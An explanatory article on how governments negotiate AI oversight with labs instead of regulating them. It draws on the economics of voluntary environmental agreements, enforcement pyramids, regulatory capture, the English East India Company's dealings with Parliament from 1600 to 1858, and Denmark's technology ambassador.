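# AI oversight when governments negotiate with labs as diplomatic counterparts

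## What it means to negotiate with a lab instead of regulating it

In negotiated oversight of artificial intelligence, a government and an AI lab agree on the terms of oversight. Labs are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable AI models. Governments deal with them through public pledges, envoys, private bargains over a single product, and memorandums of understanding, which are written statements of intended cooperation, usually without legal force. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is a recent example. Parliament bargained in a similar way with the English East India Company, long before computers existed.

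Under regulation, a legislature passes a statute, an agency turns it into detailed rules, and inspectors check whether companies follow them. A company that breaks the rules may be fined or lose its licence. It can lobby beforehand and sue afterwards, but the rules bind it whether or not it agrees. A government that negotiates has to offer the company something, such as a public contract or a promise to hold back a law, and the company may still decline. The result depends heavily on each side's outside option, meaning what it can fall back on if talks fail.

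Most real arrangements mix negotiation and regulation. *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety* (Segerson 1998) sorts voluntary schemes by how much the government does. A food manufacturer may install a hazard-control system unprompted, or under a deal in which the authorities offer a tax break or agree not to make the system compulsory. The government may also design a programme itself and invite firms to join. *Voluntary Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson and Wu 2003) models a voluntary scheme for farmers, backed by a tax that takes effect if the scheme misses its target.

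The table places the common forms on a scale from statute to handshake.

| Arrangement | Can the company refuse at the start? | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Statute with inspectors | Only by leaving the market | Fines, suspension, prosecution |
| Contract or legal settlement | Yes | A lawsuit |
| Agreement with a law in reserve | Yes, at the risk of the law | The government may try to pass the law |
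| Memorandum of understanding | Yes | Cooperation may end |
| Public pledge | Yes | Bad publicity |
| Private understanding | Yes | Usually nothing that an outsider can see |

A company is free to refuse a contract but is legally bound by it once it signs, so readers can learn little about an arrangement's strength from the word "voluntary" alone.

### Why treat a company like a state?

Denmark sent an ambassador to the technology industry in 2017. The reasoning behind such a step is that the largest companies have outgrown the usual relationship between a firm and a government. The political scientist Ian Bremmer set out the best-known version of this idea, which he calls the "technopolar moment", in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* He argues that a few companies hold a kind of sovereignty over digital space because they built it and write its rules. After the attack on the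 US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google removed Parler, a social network that the rioters had used, though no law required them to. Bremmer also argues that governments depend on these companies. When Russian hackers broke into US government agencies, Microsoft found them and cut them off before the National Security Agency did.

*Digital Switzerlands*, by the law professor Kristen Eichensehr (2019), takes its title from a speech in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged technology companies to become a "Digital Switzerland". Eichensehr finds two claims in the phrase. The first is parity with governments, which some evidence supports. Facebook then had 1.47 billion daily users, more than the population of China, and Apple ranked above Switzerland in a 2016 comparison of government and corporate revenues. Microsoft also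 went to court to seize control of botnets (networks of hijacked computers), as federal law enforcement does. The second claim is neutrality. When the FBI wanted Apple to write code to unlock an attacker's iPhone, Apple replied that other governments would soon demand the same tool.

But the companies are not sovereign, and for oversight this is the most important difference between them and states. They have no territory, and states do not recognise them as states. Eichensehr concludes that they have none of the four kinds of sovereignty that the political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguishes. Courts and police can compel them wherever they have assets and operations, and Microsoft needed a judge's permission even in the botnet cases. A company that dislikes a country's law can obey or leave, a choice that a state such as Switzerland does not face.

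Bremmer concedes much of this. He writes that corporations exist because state law creates them, and that their servers, money and staff sit on territory that states control. In a reply on a Tufts University page, Daniel Drezner points to American restrictions on semiconductors, which went ahead even though they hurt Apple and Intel. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) quotes Stephen Walt of Harvard, who would also bet on states.

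The critics are right about the law, but a narrower and more troublesome version of the technopolar argument survives. A government may hold every legal power it needs over a company and still find those powers too damaging to use. The problem also varies by government. A lab's home government has jurisdiction over its headquarters and engineers, while a small foreign state can do little beyond closing its own market, which may hardly affect the lab.

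Governments and labs may not really be on opposite sides. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) disputes the usual picture of a contest between states and AI firms, since states subsidise and protect their own firms, and the firms in turn supply surveillance, weapons and economic growth. In 2021, Bremmer described some technology leaders as wanting to make the state obsolete. His 2025 sequel, *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, argues that the same people now try to capture it, partly because AI cannot grow without state support. If these accounts are right, a government and a lab may reach agreement easily, for reasons that have little to do with the public's safety.

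### The practical case for negotiation

An official who doesn't think of a lab as a sovereign may still prefer negotiating to legislating, because legislation is slow. The European Union took years to negotiate its AI Act, and Bremmer expects any rules aimed at today's models to be out of date before they take effect. *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2007) lists similar advantages that the pollution literature usually claims for voluntary agreements: firms can choose the cheapest way to meet a target, agreements take less time to develop than regulations, and the process involves less conflict.

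Early information may matter more. A lab knows what its next model can do months before anyone else, and if relations are good, it may allow pre-release testing by outsiders. Governments could once also learn about the research from universities, but they can now learn much less that way. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay in international law, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI index tracked in 2022.

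Chatham House, the London research institute, says governments are also short of the computing power, technical staff and legal authority to examine a lab's models independently. In 2023, Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, less than the major labs spend in a week. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the whole AI Act.

These are good reasons for governments to negotiate with labs, but weaker reasons to rely on negotiation alone. Money and staff are hard to find quickly, but a legislature can grant legal authority, the remaining item on Chatham House's list. A government that relies on a lab's goodwill for information may also be reluctant to act on what it learns, for fear of losing that goodwill.

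### What a threat is worth

Economists who study pollution say a company makes costly promises because it expects something worse if it refuses. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, gave the standard model, in which a regulator bargains with a polluter under the background threat of a possible law. As the economist Matthieu Glachant (2004) describes their approach in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, the law passes with a probability, *p*, that neither side can alter.

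Lecture notes based on Charles Kolstad's environmental economics textbook, SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, lay out a game of this kind step by step. The regulator offers an agreement or does nothing. The firm accepts or rejects. If there is no agreement, the legislature passes a law with probability *p*, and otherwise nothing happens. The firm therefore accepts when

cost of the promises ≤ *p* × cost of the law.

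Suppose a law would cost a lab $100 million a year, and the lab thinks it has a 20% chance of passing. Refusing to negotiate would then cost the lab an average of $20 million a year, so it will make promises that cost up to that much. If an election cuts the chance of a law to 5%, the lab will only make promises that cost up to $5 million a year, even though its models are as dangerous as before.

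The regulator also has a limit, because it can wait for the legislature to act. Suppose the law would be worth $400 million a year to the public, or $300 million after the lab's costs. At a 20% chance of a law, waiting is worth $60 million, and the regulator should reject any deal that yields less. Suppose also, as the lecture notes do, that protection costs less when the firm chooses its own methods, here half as much. Then $20 million, the lab's expected cost from the law, buys 40% of the protection the law would have required. If benefits rise in proportion to protection, the regulator's minimum is about 17%. Any deal between 17% and 40% leaves both sides better off than waiting for the legislature. At a 5% chance of a law, the range drops to between 4% and 10%. A weak agreement may therefore be the best a government could get when a law was unlikely, and doesn't prove that it negotiated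 badly.

These figures illustrate the general results of Segerson and Miceli's 1997 working paper on legislative threats, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*. With a single firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists. The agreement is generally stronger when a law is more likely, and if the law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the ideal level of protection, though this isn't guaranteed. Results are worse with several firms, because each may hope that the others' promises will be enough to prevent the law. Labs have a version of this problem, since a pledge by six of them does not bind a seventh.

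Two assumptions in the simple model look doubtful for AI. One is the fixed probability. Companies lobby, and Glachant builds this in: in his model the polluter pays campaign contributions and gets a weaker law. The other is that a company keeps an agreement once it has made one. Most voluntary agreements are not legally binding, so the regulator's only punishment is to go back and ask for the law. In Glachant's version the polluter keeps its word only if

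cost of the promises ≤ *d* × (cost of the law + cost of lobbying),

where *d* is how much a future dollar counts against a present one. Suppose the law would cost $100 million and lobbying $10 million, and the lab counts a future dollar at fifty cents. It will keep promises that cost up to $55 million and break dearer ones, even if it is certain that the law will follow. A company with a low enough *d* may sign with no intention of complying, simply to gain time. A lab in a close race with its rivals could plausibly be such a company, since a few months may be worth a great deal to it.

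In Glachant's model, an agreement never reaches the social optimum but is sometimes better than the law a legislature would pass under lobbying, so he does not conclude that governments should always legislate. In McEvoy and Stranlund's model, an agreement can outperform a pollution tax only if the industry pays for enforcement and the enforcer can monitor firms much better, or punish them harder, than the government can.

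The evidence from pollution control mostly supports the emphasis on threats. McEvoy and Stranlund call this evidence limited but largely favourable. A study summarised in Boston College's *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* found that voluntary commitments did little to reduce emissions, while the threat of regulation reduced them significantly. However, Inaraja Vera (2025), in *Voluntary Regulation*, argues that stand-alone voluntary schemes are particularly valuable and that keeping mandatory rules in the background has downsides. Segerson (2018) weighs both the advantages and disadvantages of threats in her review of the field, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*. It is uncertain how far any of this applies to AI. Inspectors can measure the sulphur coming out of a chimney, but there is no agreed unit for a model's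 safety, so a lab can easily claim to have kept a safety promise that nobody can measure.

### When the government needs the product

Enforcement leverage is what a government can credibly do to a company that refuses or breaks an agreement. Even a very large threat gives little leverage if the company doubts the government would carry it out.

Suppose a government threatens to suspend a lab's model for a year, which would cost the lab $100 million. If the lab believed there was a 20% chance of this, it would make concessions worth up to $20 million to avoid it. But suppose the government's own cyber-defence and intelligence staff use the model every day, and losing it would do them $150 million of damage. Knowing this, the lab may put the chance of suspension at only 2%, and then it will concede no more than $2 million. Each new government contract increases the damage a suspension would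 do to the government, which makes the threat less credible.

Ukraine's reliance on SpaceX for satellite internet is a real example of a government depending on a company. SpaceX supplied Ukraine with Starlink terminals within days of the Russian invasion in 2022. When Ukraine later asked for coverage to reach Crimea for a drone attack, Elon Musk refused, and according to Bremmer, even the Pentagon could not change his mind. Cutting off Starlink to punish SpaceX would have made no sense, because Ukraine wanted more coverage.

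A government in this position can look for a second supplier, or for penalties, such as fines, that hurt the company without interrupting the service. Some of the levers that Singh and Reuel list, including access to electricity grids and semiconductors, are less useful than they seem, because a lab without electricity cannot serve the government either.

### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, addresses the general form of this problem. It argues that an agency whose only sanction is drastic will rarely dare to use it, and that companies know this. The book proposes a pyramid of sanctions. Most dealings between agency and company should take place at the base, which is persuasion. The steps above it are a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and finally its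 withdrawal. The agency starts at the bottom, moves up a step when a company resists, and comes back down when the company cooperates.

On this account, negotiation is the lowest level of regulation, and it works because the regulator can turn to harsher measures. A manager listens to friendly advice from an agency that could fine the company next month. The account also makes it easy to see what a particular arrangement lacks. A voluntary commitment (a public promise that no law obliges the company to make or keep) has no stronger measures behind it. A government that can ban a model outright but cannot fine its developer has no intermediate penalty, and will probably end up relying on persuasion because a ban is too severe.

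Ayres and Braithwaite saw a risk in their own proposal, which needs officials with wide discretion who deal with the same companies year after year. These conditions allow trust to grow, but they can also let an agency slide into working for the companies it oversees.

### How capture happens

Regulatory capture means that a public body comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. It can happen without bribery. An agency that gets all its information from the labs may come to see risks as they do. Officials who came from the industry, or hope to work there later, may favor it. Companies also gain influence by paying for lobbyists, campaigns and research. The subtlest form of influence is control over the agenda, since a company that decides which questions are discussed may not need to win the argument about any of them.

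Kevin Wei and co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of regulatory capture in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 named advocacy, 10 named the capture of academic research and 9 named the management of information. The interviewees worried most about no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. These findings reflect the views of a small group of informed people at that time and don't measure how often capture occurred.

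Newer work suggests that the pressure has grown. Chatham House reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, to $175 million, and that regulators still depend largely on what developers choose to report or show them. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, writes that governments compete over AI rules and that companies act strategically in that competition, sometimes trying to capture the rules. In the United States, Musk, who owned an AI company, took a much more direct route. He spent nearly $300 million to help elect Trump in 2024 and then, in Bremmer's account, received sweeping authority over the federal government. *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that his stay near the White House was brief.

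A weak rule does not prove regulatory capture. Governments have their own reasons to regulate labs lightly, especially the fear of falling behind China or driving investment abroad, and a lab that argues against a rule is sometimes right. Better evidence would be an agency that changed its position after a company objected and could give no independent reason for the change. Private negotiations seldom leave a record that would show this, which is a reason to worry about them.

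Ayres and Braithwaite's answer was to bring in a public-interest group. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to take the company to court. A company would then have to win over the group as well as the agency, and if the agency became too lenient, the group could sue the company itself. To keep the group from becoming too lenient in turn, they wanted rival groups to be able to compete for its place.

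The proposal is difficult to put into practice for AI. Some of what a lab tells a government, such as how to get dangerous instructions out of a model, should not be shared widely. Few outside groups have the skill to judge a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability reached so far), and those that do need a source of funding. For this reason, Wei and co-authors recommended independent funding, along with better access to policymaking for civil society. A right to sue also requires a law to sue under, which a pledge does not provide.

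### Four tests

The same four questions apply to any bargain between a government and a powerful company, whether or not it worked.

Any assessment of what the government could have done if the talks had failed has to consider the laws it could realistically have passed, the penalties it could already impose, and the harm it would have done to itself by using them. It should give little weight to powers the government had in law but could not use in practice.

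A company that negotiates with a government may come to shape its own oversight. Some influence is unavoidable because the company knows the product best. The signs of a problem are terms that follow the company's draft, officials with a stake in the company's success, and no one in the negotiations who could object.

Judging whether both sides kept their promises requires a promise specific enough that a breach would be clear, a date, and somebody other than the company to check. Governments can break their promises too, which in these bargains are often to hold back a law or keep a secret.

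Several governments have set up safety institutes to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. If an institute has access to a lab by invitation, the lab can withdraw that access. Outsiders can trust an institute's findings to the extent that it chooses its own tests, has enough time and access to run them, and can publish results that the lab or the institute's own government would prefer to keep quiet.

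## The English East India Company and Parliament, 1600 to 1858

The English East India Company was a chartered company, a private business to which a state had given a monopoly and some powers of government. It began in 1600 as a spice-trading venture. Two centuries later it governed much of India with an army larger than Britain's. From 1767 to 1858 British governments tried to bring it under control, mostly by bargaining with it.

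### What the charter gave, and what it cost

Elizabeth I's charter of 1600 gave the Company a monopoly on English trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan, a region that held much of the world's population. The Company could also make laws and punish offenders, so long as its laws did not contradict England's. Later grants gave it the right to raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers (1661), control of Bombay (1669) and the right to mint money (1677), according to Swati Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022).

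In return, the Company paid the Crown special customs duties, gave up a share of the ships it captured, defended English trade in Asia against other Europeans, and lent money when the monarch ran short, as the economist Dan Bogart explains in *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (2017).

For most of the Company's first century, the state was the side that broke the bargain. The original charter let the monarch cancel the Company's privileges at two years' notice with little justification. James I licensed a rival trader in 1604, and in 1617 he used his Scottish seal to charter a Scottish East India Company, which the English one had to help buy out. Charles I took a stake in another competitor. In 1641 he also made the Company lend him its stock of pepper, worth £63,283, and it never recovered about half of the money.

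Parliament gradually replaced the Crown as the authority that mattered most to the Company. In the 1690s the directors had a ship detained in the Thames because they believed it was bound for Asia. According to *The Government of India*, a digest of the statute law, the Commons responded in January 1694 by resolving that all English subjects could trade with the East Indies unless an act of Parliament forbade it. A year later MPs investigated allegations that the Company had spent more than £200,000 to influence the king and members of Parliament.

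William III needed money for a war with France, and the Company's monopoly in effect went to auction. The Company offered a loan of £500,000 at 4% interest. A rival syndicate offered £2 million at 8% and won the exclusive right to the trade. The old Company survived by merging with the new one, which took until 1709.

The merged Company lent the government another £1.2 million, interest-free, in return for a monopoly of at least eighteen years. After that, Parliament could end the monopoly only by giving three years' notice and repaying the £3.2 million the government now owed the Company, which was more than half of a year's tax revenue.

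From 1744, when the Company lent a further £1 million, governments stopped reopening the terms of charters before they expired. Bogart attributes this change to calmer politics and a better system of public borrowing, which meant ministers no longer needed emergency loans from the Company.

### From trader to ruler

In 1756 the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal attacked the Company's fort at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook the city for the Company and defeated the nawab at Plassey in June 1757. In 1765 the Company obtained the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes, from the weakened Mughal empire. According to Srivastava, it now taxed ten million people, twice the population of England. In Parliament in 1769, Clive claimed that the Company had twenty million subjects, an army of fifty thousand men and receipts of five to six million pounds a year.

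The first years of this government were a catastrophe for Bengal. The columnist Gautam Mukunda writes in The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026) that the Company raised its tax demands while Bengal starved in 1769 and 1770. He puts the death toll at between one and ten million.

The directors and ministers in London could do little about events in India as they happened. A letter to India and its reply took ten months, long enough for the Company's men to start a war and make peace. The directors had to leave such decisions to their officials there, and ministers usually depended on the directors for information.

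### The payment of 1767 and the rescue of 1773

Ministers first treated Bengal as a source of income. In 1767 nobody had settled whether the territory belonged to the Company or the Crown, and ministers used that uncertainty as leverage. The directors accepted that the public had a claim on trading profits but denied that it had any on Bengal's taxes. Lord Chatham, then prime minister, held that the Company's new territories and rights belonged to the Crown. After a parliamentary inquiry, the Company agreed to pay £400,000 a year, and the government dropped its claim to the revenue.

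By Clive's figures, that was 7 or 8% of the Company's receipts. The Company kept the rest, along with its territory and its army, and the question of ownership remained unsettled. The government now had an income that depended on the Company's success in Bengal.

The payments stopped within a few years. War, corruption and Dutch smuggling of tea into America drained the Company's funds. In June 1772 a banker who had speculated heavily in its stock fled his debts, which set off a financial crisis across Britain. By autumn the directors were asking for a rescue. The Company's near-bankruptcy gave Parliament far more leverage than the legal argument had. Parliamentary committees investigated the Company and published severe criticism of it. In 1773 Parliament resolved that the Company's territory and its military and civil powers belonged by right to the state.

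The directors replied that they would rather go without the loan than accept the terms. This was a risky bluff, but Parliament could not easily call it because the Company's stock supported public credit. One writer of the time thought the Company's collapse would bring down the British Empire. Lord North, the prime minister, decided not to press the question of who owned Bengal. He also left the monopoly alone because it was the main channel through which Indian wealth reached Britain.

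The Company received a loan of £1.4 million, which it repaid by 1777. The Regulating Act put a governor-general and a council of four in charge of its Indian territories. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* says the loan was made in exchange for recognition of the state's ultimate authority. That describes the principle fairly, but the Company still had its monopoly, its army and the daily work of government.

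The rescue also had a damaging consequence that nobody had negotiated over. To help the Company earn money from its unsold tea, Parliament let it ship the tea directly to America and undercut the merchants there, which led to the Boston Tea Party. The historian William Dalrymple, in DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled* (2026), writes that Britain lost thirteen colonies because of this law. The American Revolution had other causes too, but the episode is a clear case of a legislature writing a law to suit one company.

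### Fox's defeat and Pitt's compromise

When the charter next came up for renewal, North was paying for the war in America. He asked the Company for a loan of £2 million, lowered the figure to £1.4 million, and threatened to let the charter end. In 1781 he settled for a single payment of £400,000 and three quarters of any dividends above 8%. The Company did not pay even the £400,000 in full. North had the legal right to let the charter end, but France was threatening India, the Company was paying for the army there, and the parliamentary opposition had rallied to the Company's side.

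Parliament also failed to hold individual officials to account. In June 1782 it called on the directors to remove Warren Hastings, the governor-general, for unlawfully imprisoning an Indian ruler. The directors agreed in August but changed their minds in October, saying the Company could not spare him during a war.

By 1783 the scandals had given reformers an opening. Charles James Fox, who led the government in the Commons, introduced a bill to replace the Company's own management with a council appointed by ministers. The directors called this a seizure of their property. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026) note in *Outsourcing the final frontier* that the Company claimed to own whatever it had gained by negotiating with Indian rulers, although the British government had spent enormous sums defending those gains. Directors and shareholders joined forces with the king, and the House of Lords defeated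 the bill. The government fell, and the Company kept everything it had.

William Pitt, the next prime minister, asked for less than Fox had. His India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control, a committee of six government appointees, to monitor and direct the Company's policies. Ministers also gained the final decision on the Company's nominations for posts in India. The pressure for reform that Fox had used remained, but Pitt left the charter, the trade and the administration in the Company's hands, and Marcuzzi and Terzi stress that the Act passed with the Company's consent. According to *The East India Company "Interest" and the English Government, 1783-4* (1937), this arrangement did not change fundamentally until 1858.

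The Act also forbade the Company to pursue schemes of conquest. Hastings had already shown how an official in India could get around such a rule. The directors had told him to stay out of disputes between the "Country Powers", and he answered in June 1784 that the Mughal emperor was too weak to count as one. Later governors-general conquered far more than he had. By 1856 the Company and its allied rulers held the whole subcontinent up to the Himalayas. The ban failed mostly because ministers lacked the will to enforce it, since it was specific enough for anyone to see when it was broken and they had a say over appointments.

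### From a privilege to a right

Srivastava examined whether the Company's leaders thought they held their powers from the state or in their own right. The study draws on the records of all 16,740 meetings that directors and shareholders held between 1678 and 1795. Srivastava also counted how often the Company's sovereignty was an item of business at directors' meetings from 1750 to 1775. Few people then used the word "sovereignty" in a settled way, so the count includes claims that the directors expressed as "rights".

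The count rises around peace negotiations with the French and Dutch companies and again after the grant of Bengal's taxes, and it peaks in 1773, the year of the Regulating Act. The directors' wording also changed. When they petitioned Parliament against a rival in 1698, they appealed to the Company's "rights, privileges, and inheritances". In their petition against North's plans, they spoke only of rights, leaving out inheritances and also privileges, which the giver can take back.

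Srivastava's explanation is that war "awakens sovereigns". To divide territory with a French company or bargain with an Indian prince, the directors had to say what belonged to them and on what grounds. Over time they came to believe these claims. An English court had anticipated this in a case of 1683 and 1684, when it upheld the monopoly as a gift of the king but added that long possession would "in time give a right".

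The state responded by insisting that all such authority came from itself. The resolutions of 1773 and Pitt's Act moved toward this position, and the MP Edmund Burke argued for it at length when Parliament impeached Hastings. The trial opened in the House of Lords in 1788 and lasted seven years. Hastings had written that his power over the Indian state of Benares rested on Mughal law and custom, not on any act of Parliament. Burke replied that Parliament had never given anyone absolute power, and that Hastings was claiming it in front of the authority that had called him to account. The Lords acquitted Hastings, but Srivastava sees the trial as a bridge to the nineteenth-century view that only states can be sovereign.

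The minutes are good evidence that the directors' language changed, but weaker evidence of why the state reacted. Talk of rights peaked the year Parliament threatened the Company most, so some of it was probably a negotiating position. The directors' ambition also predated the conquest of Bengal, since they wrote in 1689 that revenue would make them a nation in India. Whether or not the directors were sincere, the claim mattered in the bargaining because it let the Company present every new rule as a confiscation.

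### The Company's friends in Parliament

People feared regulatory capture long before the term existed. UK Parliament's *The East India Company and public opinion* describes a worry that "nabobs", men who had returned rich from India, would form an unbeatable bloc in the Commons.

Estimates of the Company's influence depend on what historians count. Dalrymple writes that around 40% of MPs held Company stock at the time of the 1772 crisis. Mukunda says that nearly a quarter held stock or were paid by the Company in the 1770s. This category is broader but the number is smaller, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. Bogart uses a narrower measure, counting MPs who represented the Company's interest, based on parliamentary lists and Company records.

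| Date | Company MPs | Share of all MPs | Of these, with the government | Of these, with the opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1784 | 57 | 10% | 63% | 25% |
| August 1790 | 69 | 12% | 51% | 36% |
| April 1805 | 101 | 15% | 37% | 34% |
| April 1812 | 89 | 14% | 57% | 38% |
| June 1813 | 87 | 13% | 28% | 31% |
| August 1818 | 62 | 9% | 66% | 21% |

Because these MPs sat on both sides of the House, they were useful to the Company whoever was in office. In 1790, for example, 35 of them supported Pitt, who would have found it harder to govern without them. But they were never close to a majority and could not dictate to Parliament. Fox's bill passed the Commons, and the Company needed the king and the Lords to stop it.

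The government's dependence on the Company's money probably protected the Company as much as its MPs did, because even ministers who owned no stock had reason to fear its failure. In 1770 its trade supplied 30% of customs revenue and 7.5% of all government revenue. Dalrymple adds that by the end of the century its yearly spending in Britain, about £8.5 million, equalled a quarter of the government's total expenditure.

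### What an expiry date was worth

From 1793 Parliament renewed the Company's charter for twenty years at a time. Under the *East India Company Act 1793*, the monopoly would continue after the twenty years unless Parliament gave three years' notice. But ministers still had to take up the subject when the term expired, and the Company's opponents knew when to organise.

The renewal of 1793 went well for the Company. Merchants in Liverpool and manufacturers in Manchester wanted to export to India freely, and the government's negotiator, Henry Dundas, had some sympathy with them. They got a guarantee of 3,000 tons of cargo space a year. The Company kept its monopoly and its territories. It promised to repay its debts to the government at £500,000 a year after paying its shareholders a 10% dividend, but the government never received most of that money. War with France was close, and Britain again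 needed the Company to defend India.

In 1813 the same mechanism ended the monopoly of trade with India. Bogart attributes this partly to the growth of manufacturing and a campaign led by the northern towns, which sent 130 petitions to Parliament. Leading officials had also come to believe in free trade. Chance played a part too, as an assassin killed the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, in May 1812, and after the election that followed, the share of Company MPs on the government side had halved. A director admitted to having had "no idea we stood on such weak ground".

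The government's sources of revenue had also changed. Between 1799 and 1810, customs duties on the Company's goods other than tea, which mostly came from India, fell from 2.9% of government revenue to 0.2%. Duties on tea, which came from China, rose from 2% to 4.5%. Parliament opened the Indian trade but left the Company its monopoly in China. The Company also continued to govern India, although the new charter declared the Crown sovereign over its territories.

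By 1833 the Company had also lost its China monopoly. UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858* records that the charter act of that year gave the Board of Control full authority over the Company. The Company stopped trading and administered India on the state's behalf. The 1853 renewal kept it in that role but set no fixed term, so Parliament no longer had to wait for an expiry date to change the arrangement. The preamble to the 1858 statute, *An Act for the better Government of India*, says the Company held its territories in trust for the Queen "until Parliament should otherwise provide".

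Parliament used this power after the revolt of 1857, when Indian soldiers and civilians rose against Company rule and the Company's army put them down with great brutality. The 1858 Act transferred the Company's territories and armed forces to the Crown and put a Secretary of State in charge. The Company survived only as a legal entity until Parliament dissolved it in 1874.

Dalrymple counts 85 years from the first Regulating Act to this point. The British state had won, but Indians gained much less. They had no part in any of these negotiations, and British economic exploitation of India continued much as before.

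The Dutch Republic never regained control of its East India Company, the VOC, even slowly. Marcuzzi and Terzi report that attempts to rein it in failed because the same families ran both the company and the republic. The costs of governing territory reduced the VOC's trading profits, and it was effectively bankrupt when the state nationalised it in 1795. One likely reason Britain did better is that its growing class of manufacturers gained nothing from the monopoly and had the votes in Parliament to attack it.

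### Comparing the Company with AI labs

*The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, applies this history to frontier AI. It argues that labs supply software to countries that cannot inspect it, refuse it or build their own version. According to the paper, this reliance gives labs power over a country's norms, and the country eventually loses its "cognitive sovereignty", meaning control over how its people think and decide. The paper proposes fairer access to computing power, compulsory disclosure of how models behave, and guarantees that a country can switch suppliers.

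This version of the analogy compares a country that depends on a lab to Bengal, and the lab's home government to Parliament. The comparison fits small states, which have little influence over a foreign lab. It is weaker in suggesting that they cannot refuse. The Company defeated the nawab of Bengal in battle, whereas a government that stops buying a lab's product loses a service, perhaps a very valuable one.

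Marcuzzi and Terzi, writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, look at how home governments treat powerful companies. Governments let the East India companies grow because they feared falling behind rival powers, and Marcuzzi and Terzi see the United States making the same choice because of China. Their main subject is SpaceX, though they think the argument may extend to AI. SpaceX launched close to 80% of all mass put into orbit in 2025, up from less than 10% in 2014, and the US government already depends on it. When President Trump threatened to cancel the company's government contracts, Elon Musk threatened to retire the capsule that carries American astronauts to the International Space Station.

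Their remedies also come from the Company's history. Governments could attach conditions to each new contract, as Parliament did to each new charter, pay to keep a second supplier in business, put a public representative on the board, or buy a minority stake. *America Doesn't Need a New East India Company* (2026), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, draws on the same history to criticise the last idea. It argues that a government with a financial interest in a company can no longer regulate it neutrally. The 1767 deal supports that objection, since it gave ministers a direct interest in Bengal's taxes.

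The analogy has serious limits. Labs have no territory, and so no subjects to govern or tax. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of how AI companies claim authority over the future, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also lack the democratic mandate and coercive power that states rely on. Labs have no armies either. Dalrymple answers that technology companies are becoming part of the American military, and points out that in 2025 the US Army made OpenAI's chief product officer a reserve lieutenant colonel. But that officer serves under the army's command, while the Company's soldiers swore their oath to the Company.

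Distance matters at least as much. The Company's worst conduct took place months away by sea, under laws whose force there was disputed. An ordinary court in a lab's home country can reach its executives the same day. But officials still don't know what happens inside the lab, and a subpoena fixes that only if they know what to ask for.

No lab has a legal monopoly, and Mukunda concedes that none has a monopoly in practice. He doesn't find this reassuring, because he thinks the labs' valuations make sense only if one lab eventually gains a monopoly. For now, competition gives governments an advantage that Parliament rarely had. In the 1690s, when the Company faced a rival able to replace it, the state got an offer four times as large.

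Labs also have no charter, so their right to operate never comes up for renewal. A legislature could change that by licensing frontier models for a fixed term, and government contracts already expire. But the charter renewals of 1781 and 1793 suggest that an expiry date would achieve little on its own. Parliament gained little from either renewal because it needed the Company to defend India. It gained much more in 1813, when other merchants were ready to take over the Indian trade and the Treasury could do without the duties.

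## Denmark's ambassador to the technology industry

Tech diplomacy is the practice of sending diplomats to deal directly with technology companies. Denmark began it in 2017, when it appointed Casper Klynge as the world's first national technology ambassador. Denmark has no leverage over Google or Apple comparable to the British Parliament's power to refuse to renew the East India Company's charter, so its experience is a good test of what a government can get from powerful companies mainly by talking to them.

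### Why Denmark sent an envoy

The Danish foreign ministry shared the view that the largest technology companies had become as influential as states. Fortune's *Why Silicon Valley Carries More Weight on the Global Stage* (2017) includes the more specific reasons Klynge gave Reuters for the post: the companies held enormous amounts of personal data, and terrorist groups were using their platforms to promote attacks.

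Klynge's job was to build direct ties with companies such as Facebook, Apple and Google, to help Denmark understand how digital technology was changing, and to promote Danish interests and values. In return, the companies would get a channel to the Danish government. The ministry made this work one of its five foreign policy priorities, alongside subjects such as Brexit and the Arctic.

### How the office works

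The California office is small. When a researcher visited in 2024 for the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Fieldnotes from the Bay*, it had five diplomats and two interns in a three-storey building in Palo Alto. The office had started with a few foreign ministry staff working at the Danish Chamber of Commerce. The diplomats said they visited local politicians, established contact with technology companies, and met other countries' diplomats to work out joint positions.

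*Tech diplomacy practice in the San Francisco Bay Area*, a 2023 study by Ittelson and Rauchbauer for the Diplo Foundation, gives the fullest description of the practice, based partly on interviews with 37 diplomats and company staff. The Danish ambassador had a worldwide mandate and offices in Silicon Valley, Copenhagen and Beijing. The team dealt with disinformation, terrorism, privacy, digital taxes and AI. Once a year it consulted an advisory board drawn from companies, research institutes and non-governmental organisations, so companies had some say in Denmark's strategy for dealing with them.

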